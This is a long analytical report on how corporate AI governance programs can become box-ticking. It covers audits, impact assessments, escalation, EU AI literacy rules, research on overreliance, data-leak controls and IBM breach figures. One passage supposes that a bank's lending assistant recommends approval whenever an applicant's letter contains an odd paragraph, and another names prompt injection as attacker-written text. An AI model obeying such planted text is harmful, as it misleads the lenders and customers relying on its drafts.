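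The waste can grow over time. Bromley and Powell expected organizations that monitor activities with unclear results to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their core goals. At the bank, the engineer who could have tested the permission rule might instead spend that time filling in a third questionnaire about it.

In corporate risk programs, these gaps can arise through at least five more specific mechanisms, each with its own warning sign and remedy.

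### Activity replaces outcome as the measure

The best data on the first mechanism come from security training in the US government. *Federal Cybersecurity Awareness Programs* (Haney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) reports on NIST focus groups with 29 federal employees and a later survey of 96 who worked on their organizations' awareness programs. In the survey, 84 percent said their program measured how many people completed the training, and 41 percent said it used trends in security incidents. Fifty-six percent said their leaders treated compliance as the main sign of success.

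Together, the first two figures mean that at least 43 percent of programs counted completions without looking at incident trends. With only 96 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to ten points even if NIST had chosen the respondents at random. The figure for leaders is also secondhand, because the people who run the programs reported it.

Programs come to focus on training records because completion is easier to measure than risk reduction. The law requires federal agencies to train their staff in security awareness, so someone has to count who has completed the training. That count is exact and available the same day. Incidents are rarer, and a change in their number could have many explanations. The people responsible may also lack the time to investigate, since surveys cited in Haney and Lutters's *From Compliance to Impact* found that most security awareness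 professionals do the job part-time.

A good warning sign is a headline measure that could reach 100 percent while harm increased. "All 62 of our AI systems have an impact assessment" is one. The remedy is to report an outcome next to each activity, and for security training Haney and Lutters list several candidates:

- incidents related to what the training covered;
- reports of suspicious activity from staff;
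- click rates on fake phishing emails;
- how many people view the awareness materials;
- feedback from surveys and interviews.

Some of these measures are more useful than others. Views of the materials are another count of activity. Click rates are easy to manipulate, even by accident, because they depend heavily on the lure. A team in San Diego could have made its program look successful by switching from the vacation policy email to the password reset. Incident numbers may rise because staff have become better at reporting. For the lending assistant, the bank could draw a random sample of decisions each month and have someone redo them from the customer's file without seeing the assistant's draft. That would take more work than counting course completions, but it would measure the errors that reach customers.

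### The assessor depends on the assessed

A company usually chooses and pays the firm that audits it, and an internal reviewer may report to the manager whose product is under review. An auditor with 20 clients paying similar fees risks losing a twentieth of its income if it fails one of them. If it passes a system with a hidden flaw, the flaw may never come to light. Even an honest auditor therefore has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt on close calls.

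The people who rely on the audit may not push for a tougher one. Meyer and Rowan noted that inspection implies distrust and can damage morale, and that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies often accept an organization's credentials at face value. A business partner whose own rules only require having the bank's certificate on file has little reason to ask how the auditor reached its verdict.

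Assessors also rely on the people they assess for information, which can mislead even an assessor with no financial interest. Suppose the lending assistant gets 1 percent of decisions wrong when the payslip is a clean PDF and 12 percent wrong when it is a photograph, and 30 percent of customers send photographs. The true error rate is 4.3 percent. If the product team supplies 500 test files and picks clean PDFs because they are easier to share, the assessor will find about five errors and honestly report a rate of 1 percent.

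Two warning signs are reviewers who never make a serious finding and reports first drafted by the team under review. The board's audit committee could hire the assessor and have sole power to dismiss it. The assessor should also draw its own sample from the live system, and a second assessor could recheck a few of the results. However, outside assessors know less about the system. An engineer who built the assistant, for example, would know at once to test it with photographs.

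### People who see a problem can't stop the system

A loan officer may be the first to notice that the AI lending assistant recommends approval whenever an applicant's letter contains an odd paragraph. She can tell her manager, who can file a ticket with the IT department. The head of lending could switch the assistant off that afternoon, but sees only a monthly slide on how many officers use it.

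*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) simulated how people at different levels of a consumer lender might apply the NIST framework. A language model, GPT-5.5, was given the framework and answered as a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system. Each answer concerned either a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan risk or an LLM assistant for the staff who assess loans. Each also addressed one of three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, or staff who had come to rely on the system too much. The model gave five answers for each of the 24 combinations of role, system and problem, for a total of 120.

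A language model then scored the answers against a rubric. One criterion was "governance value", meaning that the proposed work would improve the lender's ability to do things like notice problems, make decisions and correct mistakes. Another was whether the work would plausibly reduce the likelihood or impact of harm. All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and saying who was responsible for what. But only 57 received a full yes for governance value, and 22 of those also received one for risk reduction.

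A language model both played the roles and scored the answers, so the result does not show that 22 in 120 real risk programs work. The count also depends on a strict cutoff, because Simons and Broniatowski grouped answers scored "partial" with those scored "no". They say they weren't trying to predict how real people would behave. The simulation is useful as an illustration of how a program could fail even if everyone in it understood the framework.

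All 30 answers from the top executive were scored as having governance value, compared with 18 of 30 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority rather than better reasoning. Executives could pause a system or pay for a fix, while people closer to the work could mostly produce controls and reports that others had to act on.

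The scoring partly guarantees this result. An answer needed a strong connection to someone with the power to act, which executives have by definition, and doing well on other criteria couldn't make up for a weak connection. Simons and Broniatowski call the test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who could decide what. That is true, but real middle managers also have allies, reputations and chances to talk to executives informally.

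More oversight could make the problem worse. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that companies respond to regulation by adding committees and compliance functions, which spreads authority over an AI system among so many people that nobody can act quickly. Some of the new bodies, such as advisory committees without a veto, may have no power over deployment. The argument is plausible but purely theoretical, and more oversight could help in a company where nobody had been responsible for AI before.

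Two warning signs are a log full of concerns marked "noted" and staff who can't name the person who could switch the system off. One remedy is to let someone close to the work pause the system, but have someone more senior decide whether to restart it. If someone paused the lending assistant by mistake, officers would write their own letters for a day, so the bank can give many people this power. Pausing a fraud detection system could itself cause losses, so the bank might instead set a deadline for an executive to answer a warning.

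### The assessment covers the wrong object

The bank could test the assistant's language model thoroughly and still miss what happens when tired officers use it. For example, the officers may check less carefully as the model improves.

Simons and Broniatowski say the right thing to assess is the "AI system-in-use", which includes the work routines, supervision and human judgment around the model. They asked how well the NIST framework fitted each of their two systems. The table shows how many of the 60 answers about each system received full marks.

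| Judgment | Conventional model | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fits the system | 60 | 33 |
| Governance value | 27 | 30 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 | 5 |

Governance value was about as common for the LLM assistant as for the conventional model, but risk reduction was much rarer. The proposed explanation is that a conventional model produces scores, which a lender can check against thresholds and monitor over time. An assistant can influence which facts an officer notices and how she justifies a decision, and the lender has no single number to monitor.

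Poor fit accounts for most of the difference between the assistant and the conventional model, at least arithmetically. Of the 30 answers about the assistant that had governance value, 19 lacked full fit, and none of those reached risk reduction. Five of the other 11 did. If the 19 had reached it at the same rate, the assistant's total would have been about 14 instead of five, not far from the conventional model's 17.

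But the judgments of fit and risk reduction were not independent. Under the rubric, fit depended partly on whether the organization controlled the means of correcting a problem, and risk is hard to reduce without those means. The conventional model also received full marks for fit in all 60 answers, including the 20 about staff relying on it too much, which is odd because loan officers can defer to a risk score as easily as to a paragraph of text. The contrast between the two systems is therefore probably overstated, although the general point about LLM assistants is sensible.

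If another company that bought the same model could use the bank's assessment unchanged, the assessment probably covers the model when it should cover how the bank uses it. A better assessment would describe who reads the drafts, how long they have for each and what they can see besides the draft. It would also test the whole arrangement. The bank could plant errors in a few drafts, count how many the officers catch, and keep all of those drafts from reaching customers.

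### The system changes and the document doesn't

Companies usually assess a system when they approve it, but the system keeps changing afterward. The vendor replaces the model, an engineer edits the instructions, or another department starts using the tool for something else. If the bank reviews the lending assistant once a year and the vendor updates the model every six weeks, the assessed version is in use for only about 12 percent of the year.

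The bank may not know about some of these changes. Frimpong points out that vendors continually update their systems in ways customers can't fully observe, though customers remain accountable for the results. The bank's document can then become outdated even if no one there did anything wrong.

The way people use a system can change too. One problem in the simulation by Simons and Broniatowski was that staff had drifted away from the intended use and relied on the system too much. For the LLM assistant, 7 of the 20 answers to this problem had governance value and none reached risk reduction. With such small numbers, zero is hardly different from the one in 20 for the borderline refusal. The prompt also told the simulated staff about the drift, whereas a real bank would first have to notice that its officers had stopped opening the files.

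This mechanism has the simplest warning sign, which is that the version, permissions or users listed in the document don't match the live system. The remedy is to approve only a particular version and use, with an expiry date and a list of changes that end the approval early. The list can't include every small edit, because people who needed a new assessment each time would soon copy the old one or stop reporting edits. The bank could rerun its automated tests after each change and repeat the full assessment only when the assistant got new permissions, users or purposes. Its contract would also have to require the vendor to give notice of updates.

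### The case for keeping records

Critics of paperwork usually underrate its value as a record of who knew what. If an assessment records that the assistant misreads 4 percent of payslips and that a named manager accepted the risk, a customer's lawyer or a regulator can later establish what the manager knew. Without that record, the manager can say that nobody warned him. People may also take more care over decisions they expect to answer for, though this depends on someone eventually reading the file.

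Records also preserve knowledge when people leave. An engineer may well delete a permission rule that slows the assistant down, unless a note explains that the rule keeps one customer's bank statements out of another's letter.

Formal requirements can also give safety staff leverage. A junior analyst who thinks a launch should wait has a stronger position if a signed policy requires a test that nobody has run. The simulation gives a small example: 28 of the 40 answers about an apparent disparity in lending had governance value, compared with 16 for the borderline refusal and 13 for excessive reliance. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that a disparity triggers familiar processes in fair-lending law and compliance, so people at every level can see why it matters. If that's right, those existing processes helped the warning move through the organization.

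A program that starts as a formality can become substantive. Edelman thought that antidiscrimination offices could build support inside the company for the law's goals, even if the employer had created them for show. Haney and Lutters observed such a change during a year at a US government agency, where a security awareness program moved from counting completions towards changing behavior. They visited the agency 14 times and interviewed the three members of the awareness team, two managers and nine employees whom the team had selected. They chose the agency partly because its program was already changing, so the case shows that such a change can happen but not how often. They did not try to estimate the change's effect on incidents.

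Kwon and Johnson's hospital study also gives the defense some support, since compliance was associated with better security in hospitals whose security operations were immature. Angst and colleagues claim that symbolic adoption leads to more breaches, which would count against the defense, but their evidence was indirect. Meyer and Rowan themselves declined to judge whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall. They thought displays of confidence could commit people to making things work behind the scenes.

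These reasons justify keeping records that somebody will use, but not a fourth form that repeats the first three. Documents can also do harm by reassuring people. An executive who sees a complete set of assessments may not ask whether anyone has tested the assistant.

### Has an assessment ever stopped anything?

The best test of a program is whether an assessment has ever delayed, changed or stopped a deployment. The test is more informative when the company has done many assessments. Suppose that one proposal in ten has a flaw that a competent review should catch. The chance that 5 proposals include no such flaw is 59 percent, so a new program whose assessments have never affected a deployment may be sound. For 40 proposals the chance is about 1.5 percent, so the same record suggests that the reviews don't work. But if only one proposal in fifty has such a flaw, the chance that 40 proposals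 include none is about 45 percent, and the record is unremarkable.

A clean record can also mean that the program is working well, because teams that expect a tough review may fix problems beforehand or drop their worst ideas. An outsider can check this by comparing early and final versions of a few proposals. If so, the changes should be to the system or how people use it, such as a narrower permission, rather than to the wording of the assessment.

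Several other checks require little more than access to the company's files and staff:

- Compare dates. If people signed the assessments after the launches, the assessments can't have influenced the decisions to launch.
- Pick three live systems at random and see whether their documents describe the current version, permissions and users.
- Raise a test concern through the normal channel and time how long it takes to reach someone who can pause the system.
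- For each regular document, ask which decision it informs and who makes that decision. Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST build its guidance around such links.

A company shouldn't turn the number of stopped deployments into a target, because reviewers could meet it by blocking harmless projects. Stopping a deployment also doesn't always reduce harm. If loan officers make fewer mistakes with the lending assistant than without it, each month of delay means more wrong decisions for customers, and the assessment should count those too.

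## AI literacy training and rules for staff use of AI

Most employees encounter a risk program through its training and its rules on using AI. A loan officer may never see an impact assessment, but she will probably take a course on the lending assistant and sign a policy on which AI tools she may use. Since February 2025, employers in the European Union have been legally required to take steps to improve their staff's knowledge of AI.

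### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the AI Act covers providers and deployers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones. From 2 February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI on their behalf (Data Protection Report, 2025). The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognize its opportunities, risks and possible harms, but it doesn't define "sufficient".

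The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, interpreted the duty loosely. An organization should make sure that its people have a general understanding of AI and know which systems they use. It should also consider those systems' risks and fit its training to what staff already know. If employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for instance, the company should tell them about hallucination. Asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. But a company doesn't have to test its employees, obtain a certificate or appoint an AI officer, and it can document its efforts with an internal record.

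In July 2026 the European Union replaced Article 4 of the AI Act with a weaker version. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still take account of their staff's knowledge, the context of use and the people on whom they use the systems. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations. According to the preamble, a strict duty didn't suit every organization and particularly burdened smaller ones.

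The stricter duty was in force for almost 18 months without any regulator supervising it. National authorities were due to start supervising on 2 August 2026, and enforcement of the Act began that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By then the weaker wording had applied for six days. A bank that gives its officers a suitable course and records who took it would probably comply, even if the officers learned little. However, the Commission warns in its answers, which were written for the old wording, that a penalty is more likely if poor training leads to an incident.

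A separate, firmer rule covers people who oversee high-risk systems, such as the lending assistant. Article 26 requires deployers to give them enough training to handle the system and keep it under human oversight. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) point out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the amendment left this requirement unchanged. Like the other high-risk duties, however, it won't bind the bank until December 2027.

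### What companies teach and what they record

According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, the European Commission has used two surveys to collect more than 40 examples of AI literacy programs from companies and public bodies. Many organizations run separate courses for developers, administrators and legal staff. The Commission has neither endorsed nor evaluated any of the examples, and it warns that copying one doesn't automatically count as compliance.

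Velasco and colleagues think most corporate training has the wrong aim because it teaches people to be productive with AI, while the law concerns whether they understand how AI fails. An officer could learn to write excellent prompts without learning that the assistant misreads photographed payslips. Course sellers also have little reason to check whether anyone has learned anything, and most validated literacy tests are designed for students or the general public. Velasco and colleagues conclude that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy program does what Article 4 calls for.

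They propose matching both the training and the records to a person's role:

| Role | What the person should know | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | What AI is, which systems the organization uses, general risks such as made-up output | Awareness training or something equivalent |
| Staff who need an AI system for their job | How that system fails, how to check its output, when to escalate | Training on that system, with a written reason linking it to roles and risks |
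| Overseers of high-risk systems | How to spot malfunction and bias, when to intervene | An assessment of the person's competence, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

This is sensible, but only the last row requires evidence of what people can do. For everyone else, the employer only records that training took place. Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates until a valid test exists, because issuing them sooner would formalize box-ticking. Britain nevertheless gives a government-backed digital badge to people who complete short AI courses, and it plans to train 10 million workers by 2030.

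Self-ratings of AI literacy are not a good substitute for a test. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) evaluated an exercise in which people play the part of a language model during its training. The 141 people who did it rated their own AI literacy at 55.22 on average, against 51.44 for 133 people in a control group. The gap of about 0.6 standard deviations is respectable, but it is a gap in self-ratings. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the control group also heard about AI's limitations.

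Measuring how well people work with an AI is more informative. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk et al. (2026) had people rank items for a survival scenario and scored their rankings against experts' before and after they got help from GPT-4o. Everyone watched a general video on AI, and one group then learned five prompting strategies against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. This design can show what the lesson on sycophancy adds, but not whether the general video, which is closer to what most companies offer, helps.

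Corporate courses usually try to do three things: get staff to check AI output properly, keep confidential data out of unapproved tools, and teach the legal rules. A course could succeed at one and fail at the others.

### Checking the output

People often accept wrong output from an AI, and expertise only partly protects them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

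*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how well tutors and members of the public judged teaching situations with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong label, about 66 percent of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with about 76 percent of the public's. The tutors' advantage was no longer significant when the AI added written reasoning.

AI output is also harder to check when the task is harder. People defer more to an AI when its output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That is a worry because people who can't do a task themselves will presumably struggle to check an AI's work on it. In a 2026 Microsoft survey of more than 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, 58 percent said they now produce work they couldn't have produced without it, though the answers are self-reported and Microsoft sells AI.

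Teaching staff to be skeptical of AI can do harm if it leads them to reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants rejected 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, about two thirds of their rejections were mistakes. They responded appropriately in 64 percent of trials, compared with the 75 percent they would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

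The experiment also varied how much detail the interface gave about the advice. This changed how often people followed the AI's advice but did not make them detectably better at telling good advice from bad. People in one condition rejected more wrong advice than people in another (43.8 percent against 35.4), but they also rejected more correct advice (32.2 percent against 22.6).

Experience with AI may have a similar effect. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) asked people to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. With the type of explanation that misled them most, people with AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 59.0 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for people without it. But when their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, experienced people were slightly less likely to switch (47.1 percent compared with 51.0 percent). The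 study did not assign experience at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

At the bank, where 1 percent of drafts are wrong, a course that made officers reject an extra 200 of the month's 10,000 drafts at random would stop about 2 bad drafts and throw out about 198 good ones. A trial that reports only how much wrong advice people rejected can therefore make a useless course look effective.

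Trials of AI literacy lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a student can become more thoughtful about using a chatbot and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Any benefit may also fade. Knowledge from phishing courses faded within months, and there is no obvious reason why the effects of a single AI lesson would last longer.

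Training may work better if it warns staff about specific errors instead of urging general caution. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends giving users plain summaries of how a system performs, since few people know what a benchmark score means for their own work. The bank could tell officers that the assistant misreads photographed payslips far more often than clean PDFs, so they would know to check the photographed ones more closely. The paper argues for this kind of education but does not test it.

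Changing the tool has somewhat better support than training staff, though not every change helps. According to earlier studies reviewed in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations of the AI's answer don't reduce over-reliance by themselves. Telling writers about the values an AI may have did reduce reliance in that paper, but people can rely less on an AI without checking it better. Showing sources looks more promising. According to research summarized in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones, whereas explanations raised trust in both. Expressing uncertainty with wording such as "I'm not sure, but" also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

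Forced checks make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In one experiment covered in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users who had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than users who saw only an explanation. But the checks that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

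At the bank, a forced check might require the officer to type in the applicant's income from the payslip before the draft appears. If this took two minutes, checking 10,000 drafts a month would take about 333 hours. If the check raised the share of bad drafts that officers catch from 60 to 80 percent, the bank would avoid 20 bad decisions a month, at nearly 17 hours of work each. That might be worth it for mortgages but probably not for small overdrafts, and the bank could reduce the time by requiring the check only for photographed payslips.

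### Confidential data and unapproved tools

A bank officer who wants a clearer summary of a customer's finances may paste the customer's bank statements into a free online chatbot. The vendor may keep the text, and the bank may never find out. Even excellent training in checking AI output would not prevent this.

It is hard to measure how often staff use unapproved AI tools. Surveys probably undercount this use because respondents have to admit to breaking a rule. Some respondents also won't know which of their tools contain AI or which their employer has approved. On AI use in general, Velasco and colleagues cite a European Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work tasks. They also cite Eurostat's finding that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, including 55 percent of large ones. Some workers may be using tools that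 their employers haven't adopted, but we can't tell how many from these figures, because large companies employ a disproportionate share of workers and the surveys count different things.

A company can respond with a written ban, or with technical measures that depend less on anyone remembering the rule:

| Measure | How it works | How data can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban | Staff know the rule and risk discipline if they break it | Someone in a hurry ignores or forgets it |
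| Approved tool | Staff can use a tool whose vendor has agreed how to handle the data | Staff prefer another tool, or the vendor has a leak |
| Blocked sites or uploads | The company's network or browser refuses the connection | Staff use a personal phone, or a site that isn't on the list |
| Data-loss filter | Software scans outgoing text for patterns such as account numbers and stops it | The officer describes the customer's situation in her own words |

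The ban is the cheapest measure and makes it easier to discipline staff, but the officer still has the same reason to use a chatbot. An approved tool removes much of that reason. Blocking tools without offering an alternative could make things worse if staff switch to their own phones, where the company can't see what they do. A company that can't do both at once should probably provide an approved tool before blocking the others.

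Filters that check outgoing text can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most of that text is harmless. Suppose staff send 50,000 prompts a month and 250 of them contain customer data. A filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly stops 2 percent of the rest will raise 225 correct alarms and 995 false ones. With more than four in five alarms false, staff may come to see the filter as a nuisance to get around. A filter restricted to precise patterns, such as valid account numbers, would raise fewer false alarms but miss more leaks.

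These arguments are about how each measure works, and we can't tell from them how much data it would keep inside the company. A bank could test its approved tool by introducing it in a random half of its branches and comparing uploads to other AI sites between the two halves. The count would miss uploads from personal phones. This would be a bigger problem in a test of blocking, because blocking gives staff a new reason to switch to their phones and the approved tool doesn't.

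### Knowing the legal rules

Legal knowledge is the easiest of the three to test with a quiz, but experience with security quizzes has shown that people can know the right answer and not act on it. Most staff also need only a few rules, such as which data they may enter into AI tools and when to tell a customer that AI was involved.

A few employees need to know much more, because their decisions can change which laws apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment among the high-risk uses. A recruiter who asks a general chatbot to rank fifty applicants may be putting AI to a high-risk use without the employer buying new software or the legal department knowing. An hour of training on examples like this is probably more useful for recruiters and purchasing managers than for the whole workforce.

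Legal courses also go out of date quickly. One written in 2025 would list eight prohibited AI practices, but there are now nine. The ninth, which takes effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The course would also include the old version of Article 4.

### How far the comparison with phishing holds

Phishing courses and AI courses are both meant to help busy people notice an uncommon problem while doing other work. Phishing training had only a small effect at UC San Diego Health, which is a reason not to expect much from an annual AI course. But checking AI output could be easier to teach than spotting phishing.

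A phishing attacker chooses the lure and can change it once staff learn to recognize it. Nobody designs a misread payslip to fool the loan officer. If the assistant tends to confuse gross and net pay, she can learn to look for that, and the knowledge will stay useful until the vendor updates the model. (Prompt injection is an exception, since an attacker writes the text.)

She also gets much more practice, with perhaps forty drafts a day instead of one fake email a month. But practice improves a skill mainly when people find out whether they were right, and she will rarely learn that a draft she approved was wrong. She may instead learn from a long run of good drafts that checking is a waste of time. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately created such a run by making the AI correct on their first ten mammograms. Errors at the bank are also much rarer than the 25 to 30 percent in these experiments,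 so officers may be even less alert than the participants were.

Planted errors could provide the feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians train on deliberately wrong AI advice and make their own assessment before looking at the AI's, but it didn't test either idea.

Researchers have good evidence that wrong advice misleads people, including experts, and some evidence on the effects of short lessons and forced checks. The main reason to hope that AI training will do better than phishing training is that months of practice with feedback might make employees better at catching an AI's errors at work, but the experiments above didn't test this. They also didn't count workplace incidents, so they don't show whether literacy training reduces them.

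A large bank could test the effect of practice. It could randomly choose 100 of 200 loan officers, plant errors in their drafts every week for six months, and tell them the next day which errors they missed. The other 100 would take only the usual course. The bank would then plant ten new errors for every officer, or 1,000 per group. If one group caught 70 percent and the other 60, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because officers differ in skill. The bank should also count the good drafts that each group rejected. Repeating the test six months after the practice ended would help show whether the officers had learned a skill or had only needed reminding.

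## AI policies, impact assessments, audits and certificates in practice

Before the bank trains anyone to use the lending assistant, it has to decide whether to allow the assistant. Corporate AI programs usually make that decision in stages, and the table shows six of them for the lending assistant.

| Step | Document | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | An entry with the system's owner, vendor, model and data | Two departments have bought the same tool, or nobody is responsible for it | The list includes only tools that somebody reported |
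| Risk rating | A short questionnaire | The assistant affects who gets a mortgage, so it needs a full review | The head of lending describes it as a writing aid |
| Impact assessment | An account of who could suffer harm, and how | Most errors concern customers who photograph their payslips | The author writes "errors are possible" without measuring any |
| Committee review | Minutes and questions | Security staff think the assistant opens one file at a time, but engineers gave it the whole database | Members see only a summary from the lending department |
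| Approval | A signed decision with conditions | Who accepted which risk, for which version | Nobody checks whether the conditions hold |
| Reassessment | The earlier documents with new measurements | The error rate has doubled since the vendor's last update | Somebody changes the date on the old file |

At nearly every step, the people who want the system also supply the information about it, which is a weakness even when they are honest. The problem starts with the inventory. A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and it doesn't show how many remain unreported.

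A company can find some of the AI tools missing from its records without asking anyone. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) suggests checking network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. In *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room*, Butler, a security executive at a health company, argues that companies should record each tool when someone adopts it rather than in an annual review. Butler would also define risk levels by how much a failure would harm the business and its customers, instead of by technical severity scores.

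Such a definition would help in rating the lending assistant. It can accurately be described as a "writing aid" or as a tool that "drafts credit decisions", but calling it a writing aid could get it approved with hardly any review. Someone outside the lending department should watch an officer use the assistant before rating it.

The impact assessment could be the most informative of the six documents, but only if it contains measurements. In the earlier example, where the assistant made far more errors on photographed payslips than on clean PDFs, the 30 percent of customers who sent photographs accounted for 36 of every 43 wrong drafts. If poorer customers send more photographs, the errors fall mainly on them, and the average error rate would hide this. A company could complete the same assessment form by stating only that officers review every draft. Butler complains that "human in the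 loop" has become more a claim about a system's design than a control, because nobody has checked that the human can catch the errors.

Mushahwar and Wagner reviewed the market for a law firm and concluded in *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure* (2026) that AI governance platforms mainly document decisions and don't enforce technical controls. At a legal technology fair, one of them asked a vendor advertising "Responsible AI" how its product enforced its data-handling policies. The representative showed her a PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins.

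### How many companies have these practices

The most widely quoted figures come from an annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM sponsors, analyzes and publishes the study. IBM also sells the kinds of security products that the findings favor.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organizations that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, of which 37 percent had an AI governance policy. In the 2026 edition, which covers 602 organizations with breaches in the following year, 32 percent had a policy, 33 percent were still writing one and 35 percent had none, according to ComplexDiscovery. The table shows how many organizations reported particular practices.

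| Practice | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

The 2025 column covers only the organizations that had a policy. As shares of the whole sample, strict approvals come to about 17 percent, audits for unapproved AI to 13 percent and adversarial testing to 8 percent. IBM's figures leave out any organizations that did these things without a policy. The 2026 column is comparable only if IBM used the same base again.

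The figures also don't show that AI governance is in decline, because IBM and Ponemon recruit a different, non-random sample each year. Even with random samples of this size, a fall from 37 to 32 percent would be just within the margin of error. The drop in strict approvals would be too, because the margin for those smaller groups would be more than nine points. According to ComplexDiscovery, the study's researchers think their sample leans towards organizations with mature security programs. If so, AI policies may be rarer among companies in general. But every organization in the study had suffered a breach, which could bias the result in the other direction.

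A new question in 2026 covered the committee stage, and only 19 percent of organizations reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI oversight. Without such cooperation, the people at the bank who approve the assistant may never talk to the people who know what it can access.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has republished figures from the audit firm Schellman. In *AI Governance Programs*, Bansal (2026), Schellman's chief operating officer, writes that 74 percent of organizations believe they could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27 percent have a fully mature AI governance program. He adds that 54 percent can't say who owns AI governance. He also reports that 65 percent have had an AI incident or near miss, but only 44 percent have written procedures for one. He gives no sample sizes for these figures.

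Bansal describes the 47-point gap between the first two figures as "where the risk lives". But a company can pass an audit without a fully mature program, so the 74 percent may be right about the audit. If they are, the gap is a bigger problem for auditors than for their clients. Bansal also reports that organizations with mature governance deploy AI agents at 3.5 times the rate of others, and concludes that governance speeds up adoption. The reverse seems at least as likely, since a company with a hundred agents has more reason to build a governance program than a company with two.

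### Why 97 percent doesn't show that access controls work

In IBM's 2025 study, 13 percent of organizations reported a breach that involved their AI models or applications. Of these, 97 percent (about 76 of 78 firms) lacked proper AI access controls, which limit which people and programs can use a model and its data.

The finding that 97 percent of firms with an AI breach lacked access controls is no evidence for the controls without the matching figure for firms that had no AI breach. If that figure were also 97 percent, the controls would have no connection with breaches. If it were only 60 percent, the odds of lacking controls would be more than 20 times as high among the breached firms. Headlines about the study leave out the figure for firms without a breach.

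The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison. About 21 percent of the 602 organizations, or 126, had a breach involving AI, and 92 percent of those lacked proper access controls, which leaves about 10 that had them. ComplexDiscovery also reports that 40 percent of the whole sample, or 241 organizations, applied access controls to AI models and data. Combining these figures gives the following:

- With access controls: about 10 of 241 had an AI breach, or 4 percent.
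- Without them: about 116 of 361 had one, or 32 percent.

An eightfold difference is much better evidence than the 97 percent, but its size is doubtful for several reasons. The two questions may not have measured the same thing. A manager whose AI system has just been breached is unlikely to describe its access controls as proper, and *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) paraphrases the finding as "inadequate" controls, which could include controls that existed and failed. Firms with good access controls are probably careful in other ways too. The sample also excludes firms that had no breach of any kind.

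Some firms without access controls may have had no AI system worth attacking, which would bias the comparison in the other direction by making a lack of controls look safer than it is. On balance, access controls very probably help, since a model that an intruder can't reach is harder to abuse. To learn how much they help, researchers would have to record firms' controls first and then count breaches, including firms that had no breaches.

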